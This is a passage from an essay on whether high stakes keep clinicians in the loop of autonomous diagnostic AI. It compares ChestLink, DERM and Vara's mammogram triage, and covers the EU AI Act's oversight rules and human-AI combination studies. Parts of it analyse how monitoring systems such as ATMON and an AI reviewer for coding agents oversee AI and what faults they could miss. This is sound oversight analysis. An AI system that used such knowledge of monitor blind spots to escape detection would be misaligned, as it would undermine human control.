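In Denmark the software would have closed about 130 films, of which 10, or about one in 13, were abnormal. The Oulu percentages imply about 1,700 closed films, of which roughly 10, or one in 170, were abnormal. The sensitivities differ by less than one percentage point, but the software missed 0.9% of the abnormal films in Denmark and 0.2% in Oulu, so the Danish miss rate was more than four times as high. The Danish hospital patients also had more disease, and the software closed a smaller share of their normal films. Together these two differences widen the gap in the share of closed films that were abnormal by another factor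 of about three. ChestLink therefore provides the least benefit, and the least reliable normal results, in hospitals with very sick patients.

Most of the Danish misses were minor. Plesner said in a news release quoted by AuntMinnie that his group could not find a film on which the software had made "a major mistake", although the software closed one of the 617 films with critical findings.

The Danish group also checked the hospitals' original reports against the same reference standard. The radiologists had identified about 72% of the abnormal films, nearly 27 points fewer than ChestLink. Diagnostic Imaging reported the gap under the headline *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. The comparison is unfair to radiologists, much like EyeArt's comparison with eye doctors. A radiologist answers the referring doctor's question and may leave out an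 old scar that doesn't affect the patient's care. ChestLink also has a much easier task, because it can reach 99% sensitivity by leaving most of the normal films for radiologists to read.

Ordinary reports are still a poor reference standard if they omit this much. A British group compared ChestLink with 82,761 clinical reports, which a separate language program had sorted into normal and abnormal, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. A study that large can measure agreement with radiologists precisely, but it will count some findings that only the radiologist missed as false alarms by the software, and it won't detect findings that both missed.

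All these studies also leave out films the software can't handle. In Oulu the researchers excluded children, pregnant women, films taken in other positions and films with technical faults. A hospital still needs radiologists for all of these, so the savings across its whole workload are smaller than the table suggests.

### How hospitals use ChestLink

In 2022 Oxipit expected fully autonomous use to begin in early 2023, with the software reporting about 30% of cases on average, according to Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now*. Hospitals have been slower. Leiden has worked with the company since 2018 and has tested the software on about 20,000 films, but a physician still validates each result before it goes to the patient or the referring doctor. Oxipit's case study attributes this validation step to Dutch and EU law.

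In June 2025 Oxipit (2025) announced a pilot at Vestre Viken, a Norwegian hospital trust, to evaluate automation and decision support in clinical practice. The Swedish company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* markets the autonomous product to hospitals "already running the semi-autonomous workflow". More than four years after ChestLink was certified, no hospital appears to have publicly reported using it to close films without a human reading them.

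The small time savings may be part of the reason. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and a radiologist or resident needs three or four minutes for each. Closing 15–20% of them would save roughly 170 to 310 hours a year, less than a fifth of one full-time job. That is a small gain for a department that would first have to settle questions of liability, insurance and error handling. A hospital that still has a physician validate the normal films would save even less time.

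The hospital could save more by raising the threshold, and it is running retrospective analyses to see how that would affect accuracy. Closing more normal films raises specificity and lowers sensitivity, though Oxipit's case study mistakenly describes the tradeoff as a loss of specificity.

### The radiology societies' objection

The American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America opposed autonomous reading in a joint letter to the FDA in 2020, after an FDA workshop on AI in medical imaging. They argued that the software was too inconsistent and often did worse on patients from outside the places where it was developed. They wanted the agency to gain experience with physician-supervised software before it considered autonomous products.

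Oxipit introduces ChestLink in stages. A hospital first audits its past films, then runs the software under supervision, and only later lets it report alone. Before certification, the company tested it on more than 500,000 films in supervised use at hospitals in six countries. It reported no "clinically relevant" errors in the pilots, though that depends on who decides which errors are relevant.

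The three evaluations address part of the objection about new patients. Sensitivity stayed above 99% in Finland, Denmark and the Netherlands, while the number of films the software could close varied widely. Cautious rule-out software should behave this way in an unfamiliar hospital, leaving more films for radiologists when it is uncertain instead of missing disease. But each evaluation covered only one period, and a new X-ray machine that produces smoother-looking films could push an abnormal case below the threshold. Addressing the societies' concern about accuracy over time requires monitoring the software after installation.

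The societies have since become less categorical. In January 2024 both issued a statement with radiologists' organizations from Europe, Canada, Australia and New Zealand on buying and monitoring AI tools. The statement treats suitability for autonomous use as something to assess for each product.

For tuberculosis, the World Health Organization has gone further than the radiology societies. Since 2021 it has advised that software may replace human readers of digital chest X-rays when health workers screen people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and the WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Many of the countries with the most tuberculosis have few radiologists, so without software the X-rays often go unread. A positive result leads to a sputum test that can correct a false alarm. Programs choose their own threshold for a positive result, and one with few sputum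 tests may raise it to test fewer people, though it will then miss more cases. In its effect on patients, this screening is closer to American retinal screening than to ChestLink, although ChestLink also reads chest X-rays.

### Skin lesions

Dermatologists in the United Kingdom receive about 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. These figures come from *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use.

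DERM sorts these urgent referrals. A staff member photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens, a magnifying attachment that shows structures below the surface. The software assigns the lesion to one of seven categories, such as melanoma, and picks the most serious one if the lesion has features of several. A patient with a benign result leaves the urgent pathway with advice on when to come back. If the result is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the images remotely. About a quarter of urgent lesions are not eligible, such as those under hair, on a nail or on the sole of the foot.

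Skin Analytics announced DERM's Class III certificate on 6 February 2025. The company's *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system* advertises 99.8% accuracy in ruling out cancer, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. These are presumably negative predictive values (NPVs), which depend on how common cancer is. If 6% of patients have cancer and dermatologists correctly clear about three-quarters of the others, an NPV of 98.9% would mean dermatologists miss about one cancer in eight, but in the studies NICE reviewed they missed one in 16 or fewer. The two percentages probably come from groups with different cancer rates, so the comparison means little.

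NICE relied mainly on two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists.

| Study and comparison | Sensitivity, DERM | Sensitivity, dermatologists | Specificity, DERM | Specificity, dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005, remote review of images | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) | 97.0% (88.7–99.5) | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| DERM-003, face-to-face examination | 96.0% (92.6–98.0) | 93.8% (90.0–96.3) | 45.0% | 77.4% |

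NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM is less sensitive than dermatologists, because the confidence intervals overlap. This does not show that DERM is as sensitive, since neither study tested for equivalence and the DERM-005 interval is wide enough that the software could miss 15 of every 100 cancers. In DERM-003, the software would also have kept more than half of the patients without cancer in the urgent pathway, while dermatologists would have kept under a quarter.

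In the company's own data from NHS use, sensitivity was 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma. The dataset contains 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 were assessed with a recent software version and had a final diagnosis usable in the calculation.

Another Skin Analytics product, DERM+, shows how high sensitivity can leave clinicians with many harmless lesions to read. In a study of lesions that doctors had selected for biopsy, it found every squamous cell carcinoma and 93.7% of melanomas, but its specificity was 24.4%, according to HealthDay's *AAD* (2026). It would have cleared about 117 of the 479 harmless lesions and 8 of the 126 melanomas. Doctors don't biopsy obviously harmless lesions, so specificity would be higher among ordinary referrals.

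### Does a second human look help?

Hospitals can have a clinician check the software's discharges until they trust it. NICE's external assessors estimated that this check would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. But at two NHS hospital trusts, clinicians overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges.

If 60 of 1,000 urgently referred patients had cancer, and specificity were the roughly 73% that those trusts observed, the software would discharge about 689 people, three of them with cancer. Reviewers would have to look at all 689 to catch about two of those three. If they overturned 45% of the discharges, they would send about 310 people back into the queue. Some of those people may need a dermatologist for another reason, but the review would still use up nearly half of the capacity that the software frees, as well as the reviewers' time.

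In published comments on NICE's draft, which would have limited DERM to research, NHS England argued that only automated software reduces dermatologists' load, because remote review uses the same dermatologists as face-to-face clinics. It added that as many as 48% of skin malignancies may turn up in the routine queue, where patients wait much longer. Dermatologists who stop reviewing harmless lesions could find some of those cancers sooner.

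The committee doubted that the time would become available. A patient the software discharges may still have a rash or growth that needs treatment, and DERM recognizes only six kinds of benign lesion. A dermatologist could have diagnosed the problem at the first appointment, but after an automated discharge the patient may join the routine queue and need the appointment anyway.

### NICE's three-year condition

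In May 2025 NICE recommended DERM for use in the NHS for three years while its maker, Skin Analytics, collects more evidence. The company must confirm every year that this work is on track, and NICE can withdraw the recommendation if it is not. Hospitals must monitor the software's accuracy. At the end of the period, NICE will decide whether the NHS should adopt it routinely.

After objections to the committee's recommendation, a resolution panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, under which DERM would have qualified for use during the evidence period. The panel changed the recommendation on procedural grounds, without new accuracy data. The approval therefore reflects NICE's rule on how much uncertainty to accept for promising technologies more than confidence in the software.

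For people with black or brown skin, NICE requires a healthcare professional to review the software's result. The DERM-003 study included no one with black skin, and only 1% of participants in DERM-005 had black skin. In the company's more recent data on people with darker skin, the software missed no cancers, but the data included few cancers. If there had been 20, for example, finding all of them would still be compatible with a true miss rate of 17%.

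This evidence will be slow to collect, because fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. The software also can't assess lesions on the palms and soles, which are more common in these groups and carry a higher risk of cancer. The clinical experts recommended that future studies measure skin color with an instrument instead of the usual six-step visual scale.

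Skin Analytics replied that human assessment fails these patients too, since clinicians are less accurate on darker skin and Black and Asian patients more often end up on the slow routine list. That is a good reason to want better tools, but it doesn't show that this one works for these patients. Reviewing their cases adds little work, since they are a small share of urgent referrals in most of the country.

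### The October 2026 results

The largest report on DERM-type software working without review came from a dermatology conference in Vienna that ended on 3 October 2026. Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues followed 8,391 patients at two hospital sites (HealthDay, 2026). Of the patients asked, 86% agreed to let the software decide alone.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software judged suitable for discharge | 37% | 32% |
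| Software discharged after exclusions | 31% | 25% |
| Dermatologists discharged from images | 24% | 25% |

The remaining patients, about half, needed further care. Between 26% and 29% of patients had a biopsy, compared with 43% under conventional face-to-face care. The rate of routine follow-up was 12%, compared with 27% when dermatologists reviewed images without the software. The investigators described false negatives as rare and found no adverse outcomes within the available follow-up.

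The biopsy figures are hard to interpret because nobody randomized the patients, and doctors tend to send higher-risk patients, such as those with several lesions or a history of skin cancer, straight to a face-to-face appointment. Missed cancers may also be undercounted, because patients whom the software discharges have no biopsy. The hospital learns of a miss only if the patient returns, which may happen after the follow-up ends.

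The investigators estimated a saving of 2,851 clinician hours, or 62% more capacity, compared with face-to-face care. The software discharged at most about 2,600 of the 8,391 patients. If all the saving came from these discharges, it would be more than an hour per patient, longer than an ordinary appointment. Much of it must therefore come from dermatologists reviewing other patients' images remotely, which hospitals can do without AI. A grant from La Roche-Posay, a skin care brand of L'Oréal, partly funded the study.

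### A version for ordinary smartphones

On 16 June 2026 Skin Analytics introduced DERM Zero, which analyzes a smartphone photograph taken without a dermoscopic lens. It runs on 33 phone models and returns either no further action or a referral, according to HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care*. Skin Analytics (2026) says that DERM Zero has a Class III certificate and is meant for use through healthcare providers in primary care, pharmacies and the community.

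Skin Analytics supports the launch by citing DERM's record of more than 230,000 NHS patients and 20,000 detected cancers. Those patients were photographed with the lens after a family doctor had suspected cancer. The announcement gives no sensitivity or specificity for photographs taken without the lens. Digital Diagnostics' software lost sensitivity when adapted to a handheld retinal camera, which is a reason to want separate figures. Skin Analytics also claims independent proof that DERM is no worse than a dermatologist examining the patient in person, but NICE found that neither of the two main studies had tested for equivalence.

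With DERM Zero, the harm from a missed cancer also depends on whether the person would otherwise have seen a doctor. Someone who walks into a pharmacy out of curiosity may not have seen one anyway, so a false all-clear does little harm. But it could lead someone who has noticed a changing mole to skip a visit to their family doctor. NICE's recommendation does not cover this use because it applies to adults whom a doctor has already referred urgently.

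### Mammograms

Vara announced its Class IIb certificate on 2 September 2026. At least one radiologist must read every exam that the software does not close. The certificate covers organized population screening only, so women with symptoms still get a human reading. The software appeals to screening programs because about 97% of screening mammograms are normal and European programs read every mammogram twice.

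Breast cancer screening does poorly on the checklist's question about the next chance to catch a missed cancer, because many programs invite women every two years, and some cancers grow enough in that time to need harsher treatment or become incurable. EU rules put diagnostic software in Class III if its decisions could lead to death or irreversible harm, and in Class IIb if they could lead to serious deterioration. Both DERM and Vara's product can miss a deadly cancer, but DERM is in Class III and Vara's product is in Class IIb. The class is therefore a poor guide to how much a mistake would harm a patient.

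### What PRAIM tested

Vara's main evidence is PRAIM, a study published in Nature Medicine in 2025. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 German sites screened 463,094 women and used the software for 260,739 of them. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, a 17.6% increase. They also called back slightly fewer women for further tests when they used it. MedTech Dive notes that Vara paid for the study.

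The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* makes the main criticism, that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading and not rule-out. Radiologists read every exam in the study. The software labeled some exams as normal and warned radiologists when they were about to pass one it had rated highly suspicious. Those warnings can raise the number of cancers found, but they don't apply to the exams that Autonomous Triage would close. Under the certificate, the remaining exams may also get one reader instead of two, as in PRAIM.

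The radiologists also chose when to use the software. If they turned it on for the more worrying exams, the AI group would have contained more cancers from the start. This might not explain the whole 17.6%, but a randomized study would have ruled out this bias.

A direct test of rule-out would count the cancers among exams that the software would have closed, including cancers that appeared before the next screening round. PRAIM's radiologists could have found some of these, but they knew which exams the software had labeled normal and may have looked at them less carefully, so any count from the study is likely too low. In a better test, two radiologists would read the exams as usual without seeing the software's results. Vara says it has tracked every case in clinical use since 2019, so it may already have much of the data.

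### ATMON

Vara attributes the certificate largely to a monitoring system called ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring). ATMON sets the operating point at each site and tracks changes in the mammography machines, the state of the system, daily performance signals, and the rates of cancer detection and recall. If these move outside set limits, it returns the site to full human reading. Vara also proposes to use ATMON to meet the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight.

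Cancer detection is the most meaningful of these signals and the slowest. PRAIM's sites each screened about 1,900 women a month on average, which gives 11 or 12 cancers at a rate of 6 per 1,000. If a fault made the software close one in ten of the cases in which radiologists would have found cancer, a site would find about one fewer cancer a month, but chance alone moves the monthly count by about three in either direction. Detecting the fault from this count with reasonable certainty would take more than four years.

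Rereading closed exams would not work much better. In the invented example, 6 of the 50,000 closed exams contained cancer. If the software's sensitivity fell from 99% to 94%, the number would rise to 36, still fewer than one in a thousand. To detect the change four times out of five, with a false alarm in about one audit in 25, radiologists would have to reread about 6,000 closed exams. A site of the size in PRAIM that closed half its exams would need six months to collect that many, and rereading them would use up all the time it had saved. A family practice could run the retinal audit with 350 negatives because the disease was much more common.

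ATMON therefore has to use faster signals. If a new machine raised the share of exams closed at a site from 50% to 60%, the change would be clear within a week. The limits can be tight because returning to human reading after a false alarm doesn't harm patients. A fault that affects only exams with cancer would be harder to detect. These exams are about 0.6% of the total, so the software could misjudge many of them without visibly changing the share it closes. Regular tests on stored mammograms with known cancers would help detect software faults, but not problems caused by a new machine. Vara has not published ATMON's limits, so outsiders can't calculate how large a fault it would miss.

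The same monitoring is also useful where radiologists read every exam. Vara offers ATMON to all its customers, including those whose national guidelines forbid autonomous triage. Vara says more than half of Germany's organized screening program uses its software, at over 250,000 exams a month.

No screening program was using the autonomous mode when Vara announced the certificate. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that availability depends on national guidelines and clinical readiness. Guideline committees had no certified product to consider before September 2026. A program that adopts the mode will also have to decide how many radiologists to keep, because a workforce that shrinks to match the smaller workload won't have enough readers when ATMON sends a site back to reading every exam twice.

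## Whether higher stakes keep a clinician in the loop

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks". Developers can't foresee every condition in which people will use a complex model, and regulators such as the FDA enforce safety limits. One of their examples is a program that warned doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program, made by the hospital records company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

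Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks of automation to act as "a natural check against ceding too much control", but they don't expect a person to approve every decision. They consider that an extreme form of control, and predict that in most settings reviewers would approve decisions without scrutiny or the system would lose out to a less safe one. They see more promise in audits, monitoring and systems that stop when something goes wrong.

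In *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, the AI company Anthropic writes that humans should keep control, "particularly before high-stakes decisions are made". *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work tasks. In their written answers, participants preferred that AI do much of the work while a human kept oversight or the final say. But they were also more willing to automate a task when they expected to save money, a consideration separate from the task's stakes.

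These statements don't explain how high stakes should affect autonomy. High stakes might rule it out, lead regulators to demand more evidence and safeguards, or make hospitals slower to adopt a system after a regulator has approved its autonomous use.

### The cases side by side

The table compares five decisions that software may take alone with one, suspected stroke, that it may not.

| Decision | Harm of a miss | Next chance to catch it | Who sees the positives | Class | Use |
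|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referring or clearing for diabetic eye disease (IDx-DR, US) | Gradual loss of sight | Next yearly test, if the patient returns | Eye specialist | II | About 59 automated tests per 100,000 people with diabetes in 2023, all products |
| Closing up to 25% of Pap smears (AutoPap, US) | Cervical cancer found late | Next routine smear | Laboratory staff | III | Routine in some laboratories by 2006 |
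| Closing normal chest X-rays (ChestLink, EU) | Varies, up to a missed lung cancer | No fixed date | Radiologist | IIb | No public report of fully autonomous use |
| Discharging harmless-looking skin lesions (DERM, UK and EU) | Melanoma that spreads | No fixed date | Dermatologist | III | NHS hospitals, some with a clinician rechecking |
| Closing normal mammograms (Vara, EU) | Breast cancer found late | Often two years | Radiologist | IIb | None when certified in September 2026 |
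| Alerting a specialist to a possible stroke (ContaCT, US) | Brain damage within minutes | When the radiologist reads the scan | Stroke specialist | II | Never closes a case |

American and European classes follow different rules, so a Class III in one row is not equivalent to a Class III in another.

### Do high stakes rule autonomy out?

They don't if "stakes" means how bad the disease can get, because every disease that the software may clear alone can blind or kill.

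The claim fits the record better if "stakes" means the harm a wrong answer does before somebody corrects it. Stroke is worst on that measure, and no stroke software is authorized to work without clinician review. The two American decisions also fit, since retinopathy and cervical cancer usually develop slowly and patients repeat the test. The three European decisions don't fit, because a missed cancer can go uncorrected for a long time. A woman whose mammogram the software wrongly marks as normal may wait two years for another, and a patient with melanoma whom DERM discharges has no next appointment. This version of the claim therefore fitted the record only until Europe began certifying rule-out products in 2022.

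Autonomous diagnosis may still be off limits in emergencies, but stroke is only one example. A radiologist reads stroke scans anyway, and the AI's alert already saves time, so companies may have had little reason to seek authorization for use without clinician review.

The table also can't show how often high stakes stopped a product, because it includes only products that regulators accepted. The FDA publishes its authorizations but generally not the requests it declines, and a company that gives up after an early meeting with the agency usually leaves no public record.

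### Do high stakes raise the evidence and safeguards demanded?

AutoPap is a rare case in which a regulator's hesitation was public. The FDA allowed it to do the initial screening of slides only after an advisory panel had asked for better studies, and even then imposed strict limits.

The published evidence is not consistently stronger where the stakes are higher. IDx ran a prospective trial of the process clinics would use, for a slow disease that patients are retested for every year. Vara's main published study tested a different process from the one on its certificate, for a cancer with two years between screenings. The notified body may have seen better data than the public has, but outsiders can't check, because EU law requires a public summary of the clinical evidence for implants and Class III devices but not for a Class IIb product like Vara's.

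Safeguards fit the claim better. Vara's product comes with ATMON and NICE attached conditions to DERM, while IDx-DR has no comparable requirement after launch.

ChestLink has higher sensitivity than IDx-DR mainly because, like Scotland's software, it can leave doubtful cases to people who would read them anyway. Its higher sensitivity is therefore not in itself a sign of stricter standards.

### Do high stakes slow use after authorization?

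Adoption has mostly been slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes much of their argument but accepts that adoption in safety-critical fields is slow. It disagrees with them about why adoption is slow and whether it will stay that way.

Scotland introduced its autograder for diabetic eye disease nationally in 2012, while American clinics barely used autonomous tests for it in 2023. The disease is the same in both countries, so the stakes can't explain the difference. Scotland had a national program with cameras, graders and a growing workload, so the software removed work that the program was already paying for. An American family practice has to buy a camera, train an assistant, learn a new billing code and follow up on referrals.

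Safety regulation was also a small part of the American delay, since the billing code took far longer than the FDA's review. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of electrification better than their argument about dangerous tasks. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. A clinic that fits a retinal camera into a ten-minute visit has a smaller version of the same problem.

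DERM is some evidence against the claim that higher stakes slow adoption. Skin cancer can be fatal and discharged patients have no scheduled retest, yet the NHS has used the software on a large scale. ChestLink was certified before DERM received its Class III certificate, but no hospital has publicly reported using ChestLink without a human reader. The stakes are probably part of the reason, since a hospital has to decide who is responsible for a missed tumor, but the small time savings are also a reason to hesitate.

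### What autonomy follows instead

If stakes explain so little, something else must explain which decisions companies and regulators have handed over.

In these cases, the software can send a patient home but never starts a treatment. A person decides whether to operate, inject or irradiate. Reversibility explains this limit, but it explains less well why the software may give an all-clear. An all-clear is reversible only if somebody looks again, and a second look isn't required for skin lesions or chest X-rays.

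Diagnostic AI probably needs measurable accuracy to be authorized to work without clinician review. Each authorized product answers a question that an expert panel, a biopsy or a later test can settle, so a company can count the errors. Those counts can mislead, as they did for the sepsis program. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Testing on old records therefore gave the program a clue it wouldn't have when hospitals needed a warning. Measurable accuracy also isn't enough for authorization, because companies have measured the accuracy of stroke software too, and it is still allowed only to raise alerts.

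A shortage of specialists is why the WHO accepts software in place of human readers for tuberculosis screening, and why NHS England wanted DERM to work without clinician review. But a shortage leads to such use only if somebody gains by relieving it. A European screening program has a fixed budget and saves money on every mammogram that no person has to read. American insurers generally pay radiologists for each scan they interpret, so a practice that closed normal scans unread would lose income. That may be part of the reason American companies have sold tools that help radiologists read more scans, though the FDA's rules also favor such tools.

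Accepting liability has mattered least. IDx publicly promised to do so, and its competitors got FDA clearance without a similar promise. The promise may have reassured some family doctors, but it didn't make the test common.

The share of normal cases may matter more than any of these. Nearly all screening mammograms and urgent skin referrals turn out not to be cancer, so an AI can close many cases with little chance of missing one. In the Danish hospitals, where most chest X-rays were abnormal, ChestLink could close few of them. But when disease is rare, mistakes are also harder to find in an audit, so the decisions most attractive to automate can be the hardest to monitor.

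There are too few products and too many possible explanations to separate these factors statistically. At most, the record shows that severity alone poorly predicts whether a product requires clinician review.

### The case for the claim, and the reply

People who believe that high stakes keep humans involved can make a good case. The software answers one narrow question about one kind of image, and a person takes over whenever it finds something. Few patients have had a decision from it, and the retinal products make up well under 1% of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 2025. Most of the others assist a clinician. On this view, autonomous diagnosis is a small exception, and its limits show that regulators take the need for clinician review seriously.

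The weakness in this defense is that risky cases go to a person only if the software detects them. If it misses a cancer, it closes the exam without anyone reviewing it.

Device counts are also a poor guide to how people use the devices. Staff may treat the absence of an alert from assistive stroke software as an all-clear, as the FDA feared in 2022. The hospital in Leiden has a physician validate the results of software certified to work alone.

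The best counterexample to the claim that higher stakes keep a clinician in the loop is European bodies' recent certification of software to rule out two cancers, one of them in a mass screening program. The screening decision could eventually apply to half the women in a country's program, so it is not narrow. Low adoption so far is weak evidence for the claim, because no program could have adopted a certified product before September 2026. The claim will look much stronger if, by 2029, several programs have considered the product and declined it because of the risk.

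### Does a human check make the decision safer?

Whether a clinician's second look helps depends partly on which of the AI's answers the clinician may change, though most people who want a clinician in the loop assume it can only help.

Having a clinician recheck only the all-clears, as some hospitals do with DERM, can find more disease but also causes more false alarms, whereas requiring a clinician to confirm each positive result can only lower sensitivity. In the EyeArt trial, general ophthalmologists identified only about a fifth of the diseased eyes. If they had needed to confirm every positive from the software, they and the software together would have found no more than that.

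Clinicians who see the software's answer may also change their own. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with category ratings that supposedly came from AI, some deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Real software is wrong less often than the suggestions in this experiment were, and radiologists may be more careful with real patients, but the drop among very experienced radiologists is still large enough to be a concern.

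Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Combining them tended to improve results when the humans alone were better than the AI, and to worsen results when the AI alone was better. This makes sense because a person who is usually less accurate than the software will usually be wrong to overrule it.

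*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with ordinary references. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with ordinary references. Written cases favor the model, since somebody has already examined the patient and chosen what to write down. The trial is therefore better evidence that physicians didn't take advantage of a good tool than that the tool could replace them.

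Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions the wrong weight. They concluded that, unless radiologists can correct this, a hospital should usually assign each case either to the software or to a radiologist working without AI help. Autonomous rule-out divides cases in a similar way, with the software clearing some and radiologists reading the rest.

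*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers from Vara and elsewhere, tested such a division on past mammograms. The software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. But when it decided only the exams it was most certain about and left the rest to a radiologist, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher and specificity 1.0 point higher than for the radiologist alone. This arrangement is closer to Vara's certified use than the one in PRAIM, but the study was a simulation, and the software also decided some clearly suspicious exams, which the certified product must pass to a radiologist.

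The best randomized evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial of about 106,000 women led by Kristina Lång of Lund University. Software sent most exams to one radiologist instead of two, which cut the reading workload by 44%. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 under ordinary double reading. Removing one reader from most exams therefore did no detectable harm. Since a radiologist still read every exam, the trial doesn't show what would happen if no radiologist did.

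Long use of AI may also make people worse at checking it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, so other changes at the centers could explain part of the fall. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that "oversight degrades the overseer", most of all for rare events.

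Software that rules out disease may damage radiologists' skills less than software that assists them. If it finalizes half of mammograms without a radiologist and nearly all of those are normal, the remaining exams contain cancer about twice as often, and radiologists get more practice at finding it. The hard job is monitoring the software, because a serious fault might not appear for years.

### The EU's human oversight duty

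EU law requires more human oversight of high-risk AI as the stakes rise. Article 14 of the AI Act obliges companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and the oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

Medical AI counts as high-risk whenever a notified body has to assess the device, as one does for ChestLink, DERM and Vara's product. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that trade associations lobbied for the device rules alone to govern medical AI, but lawmakers refused. However, they postponed the duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026.

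According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output and override it, while staying aware that they may rely on it too much. The article requires a human check of each case only for remote biometric identification (recognizing people at a distance, for instance by their faces), where two competent people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it. Oxipit attributes the physician's validation step in Leiden partly to EU law, but it can't mean this article, which doesn't yet apply and wouldn't require the step.

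National device regulators in the EU coordinate through a group called MDCG, whose guidance (MDCG, 2025) describes human oversight as one of several measures for reducing risk. It tells companies to make the design safe first, then add alarms where some risk remains, and then inform users. It also warns that intervention can be dangerous, so a highly autonomous surgical robot shouldn't let a person interrupt a critical part of an operation if that would leave the patient at risk.

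Vara presents ATMON as the oversight that the Act demands. Its chief executive, Jonas Muff, compares it to an autopilot that hands control back for takeoff and landing, The Next Web reports. In support of Vara's claim, the Act's article on oversight lets a company build oversight measures into the product, and ATMON puts a site into a safe state, full human reading, when something looks wrong. ATMON is also more than a written procedure telling someone to check the output, which wouldn't be enough to comply, according to the commentary *EU AI Act human oversight*, because the system itself must make the check possible.

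But the article requires oversight by "natural persons", and ATMON is software. It switches automatically when a measured signal moves, so it could miss something its designers never thought to measure but a person might notice, such as several cancers in women whom the software had recently cleared. ATMON alone therefore probably falls short, but it would have a good chance of meeting the duty if each site also had a named radiologist who saw its signals, understood its limits, could reopen a closed exam and could switch the autonomous mode off. Rereading a sample of closed exams would also help, because otherwise nobody would see the output that overseers are supposed to be able to interpret. No regulator or court has decided the question.

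The duty may also not apply to products already on sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets a company keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new obligations if it sold the first unit of that model before they apply and the design remains unchanged. Vara's certificate predates the deadline by almost two years. If Vara also puts the autonomous product into service before August 2028, the duty would apply to it only after a significant design change. Companies that often improve their software would lose this exemption, which gives them a reason not to update older models.

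The rules could change again before then. The Commission may limit parts of the AI Act where device law already gives equal protection, and it must publish guidance on how the two fit together by 1 August 2027. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI. Taylor Wessing expects the overlap to be settled mainly through that proposal, so Article 14 might never apply in its present form to diagnostic software.

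### From fixed classifiers to AI agents

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about AI in general, and much of the current argument is over AI agents, programs that use tools to take actions such as editing files or sending messages. Retinal software differs from an agent in ways that make its success weak evidence that agents are ready to act alone.

IDx-DR gives one of two answers about one kind of photograph, and IDx locked the software before testing it, so the company could measure how often it misses disease and print the figure on the label. An agent chooses a sequence of actions, so small error rates add up. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, a 20-step task goes entirely right about 82% of the time. But errors often aren't independent, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists several ways they spread, such as when an agent stores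 a wrong result and reuses it, or when one mistake causes several later ones.

Someone also has to decide which actions count as high-stakes. For diagnostic software, the regulator decides this before the product can be sold. For agents, the user or the software often decides it during the work. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that people stop reading approval requests carefully after they get enough of them. Cursor's *Auto-review* describes its solution, in which a second AI reviews each action before it runs and judges how much is at stake. The agent does slow down when the stakes rise, as the claim predicts, but it relies on software to judge them.

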